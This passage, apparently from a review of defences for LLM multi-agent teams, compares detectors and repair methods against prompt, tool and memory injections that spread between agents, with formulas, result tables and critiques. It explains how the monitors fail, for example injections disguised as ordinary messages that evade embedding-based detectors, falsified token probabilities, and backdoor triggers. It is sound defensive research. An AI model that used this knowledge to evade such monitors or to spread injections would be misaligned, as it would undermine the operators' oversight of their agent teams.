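The gains are large for the tool attack and for the memory attack on CSQA, where XG-Guard matched or beat G-Safeguard without labels. On CSQA with prompt attacks, however, ASR@3 did not change even though the AUC rose by more than 15 points. By the same calculation as before, XG-Guard caught 159 of the 180 attackers there and BlindGuard caught 124. Catching 35 more attackers should have protected some agents, so either the results are noisy or the attackers that XG-Guard missed were unusually persuasive.

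XG-Guard's AUC on CSQA with prompt attacks was 87.11% in the chain and 89.78% in the tree, although Pan and colleagues write that it exceeds 90% in every setting. They also used different training settings for prompt and memory attacks on the same CSQA questions. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect could not choose settings this way, so the method may perform somewhat worse in practice than in the published results.

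### An outside test, and labels from a judge

In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems...* (September 2026), Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested BlindGuard, XG-Guard and G-Safeguard on newer models and on other kinds of unsafe behaviour. They had an interest in the outcome because they were promoting their own detector, which was trained on labelled attacks, but they had not helped develop the three existing detectors.

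They tested G-Safeguard twice, first with its original training on tool attacks and then after retraining on labelled examples from each test. The first two rows of the table show tests with planted attackers. AgentDojo contains tasks with instructions injected into tool results. R-Judge and Agent-SafetyBench contain records of agents that behaved safely or unsafely without a planted attacker. All figures are AUC.

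| Test | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard, original training | G-Safeguard, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, CSQA | 78.8% | 88.0% | 33.1% | 83.5% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 59.2% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 92.2% |
| AgentDojo | 58.4% | 36.6% | 60.5% | 67.6% |
| R-Judge | 27.8% | 78.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 45.6% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 69.5% |

The first two rows confirm that training on labelled attacks transfers poorly to other attacks. G-Safeguard, trained on tool attacks, usually rated attackers as less suspicious than sound agents. On the memory attack with CSQA questions, XG-Guard beat even the retrained G-Safeguard. But its AUC on PoisonRAG fell from 99.56% in the original tests to 39.6%. Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the agents' model, since the attack was the same. A detector trained on normal conversations evidently depends on which model produced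 them.

Without a planted attacker, BlindGuard and XG-Guard mostly performed about as well as guessing, or worse. Yu, Jiang and colleagues explain that when a team becomes unsafe by itself, the agents tend to change together, so none stands out. These results are less relevant to injection that spreads through a team. Even the AgentDojo records, which do involve injection, had to be rearranged into chains to give the detectors a graph.

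Yu, Jiang and colleagues also dispute the original objection to labels. In their Agent-SafetyBench test, a judge model reads each finished conversation and marks it as safe or unsafe, which gives an operator labelled examples from its own traffic without manual work. The retrained G-Safeguard benefited from such labels. However, the judge rates the whole conversation rather than each agent, and a second judge, GPT-5, agreed with it only moderately (a kappa of 0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A new attack that the judge fails to detect would also enter the training data labelled as normal.

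Labels are clearly worth having for attacks that an operator can record or recognise. For a new kind of attack, training on normal traffic is better as long as that traffic stays the same, but *OpenEvoShield* points out that normal behaviour also changes over time.

False alarms are another problem. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard did not noticeably reduce accuracy when there was no attack, but their agents were interchangeable, so a team could easily spare a few. Yu, Jiang and colleagues set a cut-off meant to block 5% of harmless traffic. BlindGuard blocked 12% to 30% of it, and the team's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 45.0% to 34.3%. They attribute the excess to BlindGuard scoring agents relative to their own team, so that the same score can mean different things in different conversations.

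## First half of 2026: repairing misled agents and rerouting messages

The detectors of 2025 all responded to a suspected agent by removing it or cutting its links. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues argued that this is not enough, because an agent that has already adopted the attacker's claim can keep spreading it. Their defence, INFA-Guard, scores attacker agents and infected agents separately and treats them differently. PropGuard, from May, traces an attack back to its source and reruns the part of the discussion that depended on it. TopoSHIELD, published in July, still cuts links, but chooses which ones by estimating the risk of each.

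### After the attacker has gone

Zhou and colleagues supported their argument with a control experiment. After attacker agents started the spread in one round, the experiment compared teams with no defence, a defence against the attackers only, and a defence against both attackers and infected agents. When the defence covered only the attackers, ASR@3 was 11% higher in the memory attack and 30% higher in the tool attack than when it covered both. These figures are probably percentage points.

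Further spread accounts for only part of that difference. The attack success rate counts infected agents, so a team that still contains them scores worse even if they persuade nobody else. In teams defended only against attackers, the rate rose between rounds one and three by 5% in the tool attack and 7% in the memory attack. Spread after round one could explain most of the difference in the memory attack, but only about a sixth of it in the tool attack. The rest probably comes from agents that obeyed the hidden instruction in round one and were never corrected.

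Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, give a formula for when an infection can continue without its source. Their agents talk in random pairs and exchange images. The attack is an altered image that makes an agent misbehave, and that agents tend to pick again in later conversations. If *p* is the share of infected agents, then:

p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = p⁽ᵗ⁾ + ½ β p⁽ᵗ⁾ (1 − p⁽ᵗ⁾) − ρ p⁽ᵗ⁾

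Here β (beta) is the chance that an infected agent infects a sound one by passing it an image, and ρ (rho) is the chance that an infected agent recovers by itself in a given round. The formula includes a half because only one agent in each pair passes on an image. A small infection grows if β is more than twice ρ. By the formula, it then levels off when *p* reaches 1 − 2ρ/β, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it keeps growing. With β at 60% and ρ at 10%, it levels off when two-thirds of the agents are infected.

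The formula does not include the original attacker. Removing the attacker lowers *p* slightly, but the infection grows back if β and ρ stay the same. A defence has to lower β, for instance by cutting links, or raise ρ by repairing agents. The teams in the standard test have fixed links and stop after three rounds, so the formula describes them only loosely.

Whether an attack persists also depends on the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which agents wrote new skills by imitating examples in a shared library. After eight planted malicious examples were removed, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to their baseline immediately. With Qwen3, the study's measure of the attack still reached 68% in the fifth round, because the agents had copied the malicious examples into their own skills, which then served as examples for others.

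### How INFA-Guard separates attackers from infected agents

INFA-Guard uses the same kind of graph and network as G-Safeguard, but gives the network more information about change. For agent *i* in round *k*, the input consists of three embeddings joined end to end:

[ xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ‖ xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ‖ mean of xᵢ⁽¹⁾ … xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ]

For each agent, INFA-Guard uses the latest reply, its difference from the previous reply, and the average of all replies so far. In round one there is no previous reply, so it uses the latest reply for all three. It treats the messages on each link in the same way. In the museum chain, an attacker that argues for Tuesdays in every round produces a small difference each time. The second agent produces a larger difference in the round when it gives up Mondays.

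The network has one shared layer followed by several branches, and the round number determines which branch runs. The branch for the earliest rounds has one layer, while later branches have two or three and so draw on agents further away. This suits a spreading claim, which may have crossed several links by round three.

Each branch ends in two scoring functions, one giving the probability that an agent is an attacker and the other the probability that it is infected. Zhou and colleagues train them with labels for each round, so the second museum agent is labelled uninfected until it adopts the wrong day. G-Safeguard appears to have used one label per agent for the whole conversation.

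An agent can catch a false claim only from an agent that writes to it. INFA-Guard therefore assumes that every infected agent has at least one neighbour that is an attacker or is itself infected. During training, a penalty discourages the network from breaking this rule:

penaltyᵢ = qᵢ · (1 − max pⱼ)² · (1 − max qⱼ)²

In this formula, *p* is the probability of being an attacker, *q* is the probability of being infected, and each maximum runs over agent *i*'s neighbours. Suppose the network estimates an 80% chance that an agent is infected. If no neighbour scores above 10% on either measure, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour has a 90% chance of being an attacker, the penalty falls below 0.01.

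Zhou and colleagues' proof of the rule assumes that messages are the only cause of infection. But an agent that switches to a wrong answer on its own also counts as infected, and its neighbours may all be uninfected.

A last step corrects scores that don't fit the rule. INFA-Guard keeps a running average of each agent's infection probability, giving the newest score a weight of 0.3. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard clears it when it is more than two links from any known attacker and its average has risen by less than 0.05. Otherwise, INFA-Guard flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour, on the assumption that a compromised neighbour was missed. It also flags a neighbour when an apparently sound agent's average rises by 0.05 or more.

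With a weight of 0.3, a new score only about 17 percentage points above the running average crosses that threshold, so one agent's harmless change of mind could cause INFA-Guard to flag another agent.

### Replacing attackers and rewriting replies

INFA-Guard replaces each flagged attacker with a copy of the sound agent with the lowest attacker probability. The copy takes the attacker's place in the topology but has the sound agent's model, role, memory and tools. An infected agent stays in the team, and a guard model rewrites its latest reply. Zhou and colleagues expect the infected agent to recover in later rounds as correct messages come to outnumber wrong ones.

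In INFA-Guard's tests, the guard model is GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents whose replies it rewrites. It is prompted to give the correct answer to the question as well as to remove malicious and misleading content. Some of INFA-Guard's success may therefore come from a better model answering for the agents, an advantage G-Safeguard lacks because it only cuts links.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini agents in a random topology, with the team-level success rate (MDSR) in the last column.

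| Attack | Defence | ASR@1 | ASR@2 | ASR@3 | MDSR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | None | 36.0% | 50.2% | 59.3% | 41.7% |
| Prompt, CSQA | G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 30.7% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt, CSQA | INFA-Guard | 24.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | None | 37.5% | 55.8% | 67.5% | 33.3% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | G-Safeguard | 9.3% | 12.6% | 13.1% | 88.7% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | INFA-Guard | 6.2% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 98.3% |
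| Memory, PoisonRAG | None | 27.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% | 63.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | G-Safeguard | 17.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 83.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | INFA-Guard | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 96.7% |

Only the tool attack fits the argument about infected agents. Under that attack, the success rate kept rising with G-Safeguard and fell with INFA-Guard. Under the other two attacks, it hardly changed after round one with either defence, and INFA-Guard already had nearly all of its lead by then. That lead must come from the first round, through better detection or GPT-4o's rewriting, for example. On MMLU, INFA-Guard's ASR@3 was only 2.5 points lower than G-Safeguard's, and on GSM8K both ended at 6.7%.

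Corrections from a stronger model can't fully explain INFA-Guard's results, as the same comparison's figures for Inspector show. This older defence adds an agent that reviews and corrects messages, also running on GPT-4o in these tests, but has no graph detector. With GPT-4o-mini agents on CSQA, its ASR@3 was 26.9%, close to INFA-Guard's 23.3%. With Qwen3-235B-A22B agents, the rate was 76.3% under Inspector, 26.3% under G-Safeguard and 13.4% under INFA-Guard.

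In Zhou and colleagues' results for the tool attack on Qwen3-235B-A22B agents, attack success was 0.3% with AgentSafe, a defence that restricts which data agents may exchange, and 3.7% with INFA-Guard. This contradicts their statement that INFA-Guard had the lowest attack success in every scenario.

Zhou and colleagues also ran INFA-Guard on larger teams without retraining it. With 20 agents and no defence, ASR rose from 15.1% in round one to 18.3% and then 20.9%. With INFA-Guard, it was 9.0%, 9.7% and 9.1%. With 50 agents, ASR rose from 13.3% to 17.3% without a defence and fell from 10.2% to 9.2% with INFA-Guard. They call this fall "self-healing", which is a strong term for a drop of one percentage point. They report no G-Safeguard results for teams of these sizes.

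INFA-Guard's guard model added 7.2% to the agents' input tokens and 9.3% to their output tokens. Inspector added 227.1% and 74.9%, and G-Safeguard added neither. INFA-Guard would raise an operator's bill by more than its percentages suggest if its guard model costs more per token than the agents' model.

Labelling INFA-Guard's training data is the greater burden, because the labels must identify the attackers and also show which agents are infected in each round, which requires a judge that knows the right answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a problem where labels are scarce, and suggest letting a model generate provisional ones.

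### PropGuard: correcting the source and replaying the rest

INFA-Guard repairs agents while they are still talking. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agents finish their three rounds, then traces how the attack spread.

Like GUARDIAN, PropGuard builds a graph with a new node for each agent in every round. Its arrows show messages between agents and connect each agent's state in one round to its state in the next. The graph has two versions, one with only the agents' replies and one that also includes the messages each agent received, its memory and its tool results.

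A graph neural network first scores every point using the replies alone. The three most suspicious points become starting points for an "inspector", a small language model (Qwen3.5-4B) that reads the fuller version of the graph. At each step, the inspector adds a neighbouring point to a suspicious region or decides to stop. Yan and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

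reward = λ₁ · F1 + λ₂ · Σ (risk score − γ)

F1 measures how well the region matches the true path of the attack, which is known because the attack is simulated. If the true path has four points and the inspector picks five, three of them correctly, F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 0.67. The sum over the points in the region favours high risk scores and subtracts a fixed penalty, γ, for each point to keep the region small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two parts. In training, the inspector makes eight searches from the same starting point and learns from how their rewards compare.

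PropGuard then uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether the agent's state at each point in the region is harmful, and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A harmful point counts as a source if no other harmful point leads to it. PropGuard repairs each source according to its cause, for example by cleaning the memory or generating a new reply. It then reruns every later reply that could have depended on the source.

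In the museum chain, PropGuard would correct the first agent's opening reply and replay the rest of the dialogue, so it would not need to separately repair the three agents infected by round three.

The search can succeed even when the first scores are misleading. In one published case of a memory attack, all three starting points belonged to honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The inspector traced the messages back and found every real attacker, but also wrongly included one sound agent.

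The next table compares ASR with INFA-Guard and PropGuard in Yan and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini agents. Each cell gives INFA-Guard's result first.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 29.7% / 16.0% | 25.3% / 18.0% | 24.7% / 21.0% | 28.7% / 18.3% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 15.3% / 12.3% | 17.7% / 12.0% | 16.7% / 14.7% | 17.7% / 12.3% |
| Prompt, MATH | 24.3% / 8.0% | 26.7% / 7.0% | 24.3% / 11.0% | 21.7% / 6.0% |
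| Tool, InjecAgent | 20.0% / 6.3% | 20.3% / 8.0% | 18.3% / 9.0% | 17.7% / 7.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 10.3% / 6.7% | 7.3% / 5.7% | 8.0% / 5.0% | 12.3% / 7.7% |

PropGuard did better in all 20 comparisons, even though its inspector had been trained only on random topologies. The average margin was about 16 points on MATH but only about three in the memory attack. INFA-Guard barely helped on MATH, and in the tree topology the rate was higher with it (26.7%) than without any defence (23.3%).

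These figures are hard to reconcile with those in the INFA-Guard paper. For the tool attack on a random topology, Zhou and colleagues reported an ASR@3 of 2.1% with INFA-Guard, while Yan and colleagues measured 17.7%, even though Yan's undefended teams were less vulnerable than Zhou's (48.3% against 67.5%). Yan and colleagues say they followed the official settings where available. They used GPT-4o-mini for PropGuard's repairs, and if they also used it instead of GPT-4o for INFA-Guard's rewriting, that might explain part of the gap. PropGuard also has the advantage that it can analyse the whole discussion before changing anything.

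Much of PropGuard's success comes from the tracing. Without the messages, memories and tool results in the second graph, ASR in the random topology rose to 33.7% on CSQA and to 23.0% in the tool attack. Replacing the trained inspector with a rule that always adds the riskiest neighbour gave rates of 27.3% and 18.7%. However, the risk scorer and the inspector both learn from simulated attacks with known paths, so PropGuard depends on labels at least as much as INFA-Guard does.

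### TopoSHIELD: choosing which links to change

*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older method of cutting links but is more selective about which ones it cuts. A graph neural network follows the agents' exchanges over time and calculates two measures. Node risk entropy helps identify vulnerable agents. Edge attack conductivity helps identify vulnerable links and, as its name suggests, rates how easily an attack could travel along them. TopoSHIELD then prunes the riskiest links and isolates groups of agents that appear compromised. These cuts reroute messages only by limiting them to the remaining routes.

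With GPT-4o agents, TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58%, while the success rate stayed above 90%. This reduction is relative, so a toxicity score of 0.50 would fall to 0.21. The score measures harmful language rather than the share of misled agents, so it is little help in comparing TopoSHIELD with INFA-Guard or PropGuard on wrong answers.

A related framework, *MESA* (2026), estimates a link's risk from the topology alone. A link scores higher if many of the shortest paths between agents run through it, or if messages have no short way around it. It scores lower if the agents at its ends have many other links, which give them more chances to compare and check what they read.

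The links that matter most to an attacker are often the ones the team most needs. In a chain of eight agents, for example, 16 of the 28 pairs can reach each other only through the middle link. Cutting that link would stop a false claim from crossing it, but would also divide the team in half. If every agent instead writes to every other, each link is the shortest path for just one pair.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* evaluates agents instead of links. It works backwards from the team's final decision to calculate how much each agent contributed to it. An agent that argues for a wrong answer but influences nobody should then get little weight, which could prevent some unnecessary cuts.

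### What each remedy costs the team's work

Pruning is the cheapest remedy to run, but it costs the team useful work, as the *ACIArena* tests of G-Safeguard had already shown. Yan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they replaced PropGuard's repairs with pruning and left its detection unchanged. These results are for the random topology:

| Attack | ASR, repair | ASR, pruning | MDSR, repair | MDSR, pruning |
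|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 18.3% | 22.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | 7.3% | 10.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 7.7% | 11.3% | 93.3% | 85.0% |

Pruning lowered MDSR by seven to ten points under all three attacks. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per attack, which would make the differences four, six and five tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that removing INFA-Guard's repair step did more damage than removing any other part.

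Pruning still helps a team under attack, because removing a real attacker loses little useful work. *GroupGuard* (2026), which deals with attackers that work together, reports that isolating the malicious agents substantially restored the team's performance.

Replacing an agent keeps the links intact but can still remove a specialist, because INFA-Guard's substitute brings its own role and tools. In the team that analyses financial documents, if a copy of the compliance agent replaced the retrieval agent, no agent would read the filings. The standard test can't reveal this problem because its agents all have the same job. A copy also tends to make the same mistakes as the original, which makes a majority vote less useful. Ma and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier defence that spreads a harmless "cure" image from agent to agent. The cure displaces the malicious image, but the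 agents then keep choosing the cure and their replies become alike.

Rewriting a reply causes less disruption, since a wrongly flagged agent loses only its own wording. But the new text may leave out something useful. The summarising defence in *ORBIT* reduced the share of multi-part software tasks solved by 9.2 points, because the summaries degraded the information that reached the acting model. Rewriting a reply also leaves the agent's memory unchanged, so the attacker's argument may remain there.

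Cleaning an agent's memory can also remove useful memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, repairs removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the cases where the poisoning had worked, but did so without losing useful memories in only 56.1%. Ma and colleagues try to remove less. Each of their agents simulates future conversations under several personas, and an infected agent can be recognised because it keeps choosing the same image. If its behaviour has just changed sharply, the defence restores its image collection to a recent state. Otherwise, the defence repeatedly divides the collection and tests the parts until it finds the malicious images. This lowered the peak infection rate from over 95% to below 5.47%, though only for agents that exchange images.

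Replaying a discussion, as PropGuard does, preserves the most of the team's work but takes the most time. In one published example, an attacker writes to all seven other agents, so correcting its opening reply requires rerunning every agent in every later round. Replay also can repair only text, so if an agent has already sent private data to an outsider, correcting its messages won't bring the data back. *SAIGuard*, released in June, addresses this by checking messages before agents act on them.

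## May and June 2026: stopping a message before it is delivered

Cutting off or repairing an agent after it has leaked private data does not undo the leak. *SAIGuard* points out that leaked credentials can also give an outsider unauthorised access.

Attacks also become harder to detect as uncompromised agents repeat the attacker's claim or argue about it, because their messages start to resemble the attacker's. Two defences from mid-2026 therefore check each message before the next agent acts on it. Zhang, Zheng and Chen score the sender's confidence in its own words, while SAIGuard estimates how the message would affect the team.

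### How quickly a false claim takes hold

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much time a defence has. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three attackers repeating the same false answer. After every round, the experimenters asked each non-attacking agent for its answer in a separate call that the other agents couldn't see.

With three attackers, 60.5% of the sound agents ended with the false answer, compared with 0.6% when there was no attacker. Five of the six models reached half their final infection level within one round, and infection reached about 80% of its final level by round four. Agents in this experiment could read everything others had already written in the same round, so the claim spread faster than it could in a chain.

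Each infection also made further infections more likely. A sound agent had a 9% chance of switching in a given round if no other sound agent had switched, and a 66% chance if at least five had.

A detector that reads messages would miss much of this. With three attackers, sound agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of the turns in which they had been exposed to it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Many infected agents hedged or changed the subject. Huang, Zou and colleagues recommend intervening early, but did not test whether an early correction would protect the team.

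### Scoring a message by the model's confidence

Detectors that rely on embeddings fail when harmful messages resemble ordinary ones closely enough, because the embeddings are then close together too. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, propose using information that the finished text doesn't contain. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Their defence uses these probabilities to measure how uncertain the model was:

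Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

U = mean of the k largest values of Hₜ

Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at step *t*, and *H*ₜ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The entropy is about 0.10 when two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 2%, and 0.69 when they have 50% each. *U* is the message's uncertainty, and the confidence score falls as *U* rises.

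Suppose a five-token message has entropies of 0.69, 0.51, 0.10, 0.02 and 0. With *k* set to 2, *U* is 0.60, while the average over all five tokens is 0.26. A few uncertain words therefore still raise *U* in a long, otherwise routine message.

The defence can withhold any message whose confidence score is below a threshold, or deliver every message with its score attached and tell the receiving agents to discount those with low scores. Discounting keeps more information in the discussion but, like LLM Tagging, works only if the receiving model follows the advice.

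The method assumes that an attacker's messages tend to be less confident than those of honest agents. Earlier research has linked confidence to correct answers, and a model told to argue against the answer it would otherwise give may well be less confident in what it writes. But an honest agent can also be uncertain about a hard question. In the museum team, where no model is likely to know the opening hours from training, an attacker reading "Tuesdays" from its prompt might be as confident as an agent reading "Mondays" from the website.

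### Accuracy with confidence screening

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows how often the team's final answer was right, averaged over three attacks designed to resemble ordinary discussion. The first column of figures is for teams with no attack and no defence.

| Model and questions | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, G-Safeguard | Attack, GUARDIAN | Attack, confidence |
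|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 65.0% | 38.8% | 39.3% | 32.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.2% | 58.6% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | 67.0% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 79.0% | 68.1% | 66.9% | 64.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, BBH | 88.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 76.4% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
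| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 93.2% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, BBH | 73.0% | 58.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% | 70.0% |

The confidence defence did best in every row and restored between 53% and 93% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Without an attack, it never lowered accuracy by more than two points. The results do not show how much of the benefit came from withholding messages and how much from discounting them.

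G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN sometimes left the team worse off than it was with no defence, most clearly with Llama on BBH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detectors may cut off sound agents that they can't tell from attackers. However, G-Safeguard almost matched the confidence defence with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

The best evidence that disguise was the problem is a comparison with an obvious attack. With Llama on MMLU, G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 21 points against the obvious attack but by only half a point against the disguised ones. The confidence defence also helped less against disguised attacks, raising accuracy by 41 points against the obvious attack and by 26.2, 9.0 and 6.6 points against the three disguised ones. Against the last, it finished only 2.6 points ahead of G-Safeguard.

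*When Agents Go Rogue* found a less complete failure when injections were written in the style of ordinary messages. G-Safeguard had an AUC of 94.3% on CSQA and reduced attack success from 91% to 19%, while BlindGuard had an AUC of 82.2% and reduced it to 25%. But G-Safeguard's detection results varied widely, with an average F1 of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Copying the style of ordinary messages evidently does not always bring an injection's embedding close enough to theirs to defeat a detector.

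### Why the signals fade

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each signal separated attackers from sound agents over three rounds. The next table gives their results for the disguised attacks, apparently as AUCs.

| Round | Embeddings, no screening | Confidence, no screening | Embeddings, low-confidence messages withheld | Confidence, low-confidence messages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
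| 1 | 60% | 83% | 62% | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 55% | 75% |

Without screening, the confidence signal was useful in round one but had almost disappeared by round three. The embedding signal was weak from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to sound agents echoing what they read, which makes the embeddings more similar. Sound agents also become less confident as the discussion grows confused, so low confidence no longer distinguishes the attacker.

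In the museum team, an agent that confidently wrote "Mondays" in its first reply might later write that both days seem possible. That message would mention Tuesdays, as the attacker's does, and might be just as uncertain.

Withholding low-confidence messages from the first round slowed this process, and the confidence signal was still at 75% in round three. Fading matters much less for an obvious attack, where the embedding signal fell only from 94% to 90% without screening, and the confidence signal from 91% to 86%.

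In tests using Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU, the signals faded faster in teams with more links. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first round in which AUC dropped below a fixed threshold, along with the share of questions on which the team ended up giving the attacker's answer.

| Topology | First round below the threshold | Attack success in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of possible links | 3 | 16% |
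| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Random, 30% | 2 | 21% |
| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Random, 50% | 2 | 28% |
| Random, 70% | 1 | 37% |
| Random, 90% | 1 | 41% |
| Complete graph | 1 | 48% |

In a random graph of eight agents, an attacker writes to fewer than one other agent on average when 10% of the possible links are present, and to about six of the seven when 90% are. In the dense graph, almost every sound agent can start repeating the claim after a single exchange, which leaves few unaffected messages to compare with the attacker's. In the sparse graph, most agents have not yet read the claim at that point, so the attacker's messages stand out for longer.

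The ranking differs from the one in *NetSafe*, where the star was the most vulnerable topology and the complete graph did fairly well against one attacker. Density may therefore predict how long a detector has to act better than it predicts how badly a team will be misled. Useful information also spreads less in a sparsely connected team, so removing links just to preserve the signal could make the team's answers worse.

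### Access to the model's internal calculations

The confidence score requires the token probabilities for every message. Operators who run an open-weight model themselves can calculate them, and Zhang and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI's interface. But the interface did not support them for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, according to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting them with reasoning switched off, but not when the model also had to answer in a fixed data format. Agents often need such formats to pass results to other software.

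The probabilities must also come from a source the operator trusts. An outside company that runs one of the agents could send false probabilities with its messages.

Token probabilities may be less informative for other attacks. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found only small and inconsistent differences in these probabilities in agents with a hidden trigger, even when the trigger controlled their behaviour.

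*When Agents Go Rogue* proposes AcMAS, a defence that needs still more access because it reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model calculates internally while writing. AcMAS averages activations from normal conversations and flags an agent whose activations differ too much from that average. It then moves the agent's activations towards the average, correcting larger differences more strongly, and generates a new reply.

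AcMAS reduced the success rate of the injections written in an ordinary style to 2% on CSQA and 3% on GSM8K, compared with 19% and 17% for G-Safeguard. AcMAS needs the model's activations, so an operator can't use it with a model available only through a company's interface.

### SAIGuard: estimating a message's effect

SAIGuard, from June 2026, uses text embeddings to check what is about to enter an agent instead of what the agent has written, so it can act before the agent makes a harmful tool call. Confidence screening can't act this early because it can't score a message until the agent has written it. SAIGuard also doesn't need token probabilities or activations from the agents' models.

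The design follows from a pilot experiment with six agents. The experimenters ran the same task with and without a tool attack on one agent, then measured how far the attack had moved the agents' states, which are lists of numbers:

deviation = ‖attacked state − normal state‖ / ‖normal state‖ × 100%

No agent's state deviated by more than 3.00%, but the team's combined state deviated by 51.78%. *SAIGuard* concludes that an attack can look minor in each agent and still have a large effect on the system, so a defence should examine both the individual agents and the system as a whole.

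That gap is hard to interpret. If the six states were similar lists of numbers, changing each by at most 3% would change their average by at most about 3%. A simple average could move by 51.78% only if the states had largely cancelled one another out beforehand. The larger figure may therefore reflect how the experimenters combined the states. It does not show that the attack did 17 times as much harm to the team as to any one agent.

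To assess a new message, SAIGuard embeds each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages. It appends the new message's embedding to the recipient's embedding and a list of zeros to every other agent's. A graph neural network then passes this information along the links between agents. Each layer represents one round of communication, and the experiments used two layers. SAIGuard then combines the agents' simulated states into one state for the whole team.

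No agent writes anything during this simulation. *Speculative Safety Honeypot*, by contrast, uses small language models to predict an agent's future behaviour.

SAIGuard then scores the simulated states by their reconstruction error, as GUARDIAN does, using a decoder trained on normal conversations. The training compares these states only with their own reconstructions, not with what the agents went on to write, so the network can do well in training without predicting a message's real consequences.

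An experiment that removed parts of SAIGuard suggests that the simulation helps only modestly. Without the simulation, the F1 score for identifying harmful messages on PoisonRAG fell from 98.68% to 95.95%.

### Setting the threshold

SAIGuard decides how large an error is acceptable by measuring the errors on normal traffic:

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the errors from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. In the main tests, *k* is 3.

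Suppose five normal messages have errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0. The median is 1.0, and the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 4.0. The median of those distances is 0.1, so the threshold is 1.0 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.1, or about 1.44. A new message with an error of 2.0 would be flagged. If the threshold were the mean plus three standard deviations, the one error of 5.0 would raise it to about 7.2, and the new message would pass.

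SAIGuard calculates one threshold for individual agents and another for the team. It flags a message if any agent's error or the team's error exceeds its threshold, so a team of eight needs nine comparisons per message. If the errors followed a bell curve, up to about 1.2% of normal messages would exceed at least one threshold. The real rate could be higher, because the errors are squared distances, which often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

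Results were stable for values of *k* between 2 and 4. Lower values flagged too many harmless messages, and higher values missed more attacks. Another difficulty is that the thresholds do not change while the team is working. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that fixed limits can flag normal learning as an attack, while adaptive limits can miss slow changes.

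SAIGuard blocks a harmful message that arrives from outside. If someone has altered a message between two uncompromised agents, SAIGuard discards it, asks the sender to write it again, and keeps both agents in the team.

### Where the improvement comes from

*SAIGuard* reports tests with eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attack instances, with results averaged over chain, tree, star and random topologies. In communication hijacking, the attacker changes messages as they pass between agents. The table compares attack success with no defence, with SAIGuard and with two earlier detectors, including XG-Guard, the word-level detector from Pan and colleagues.

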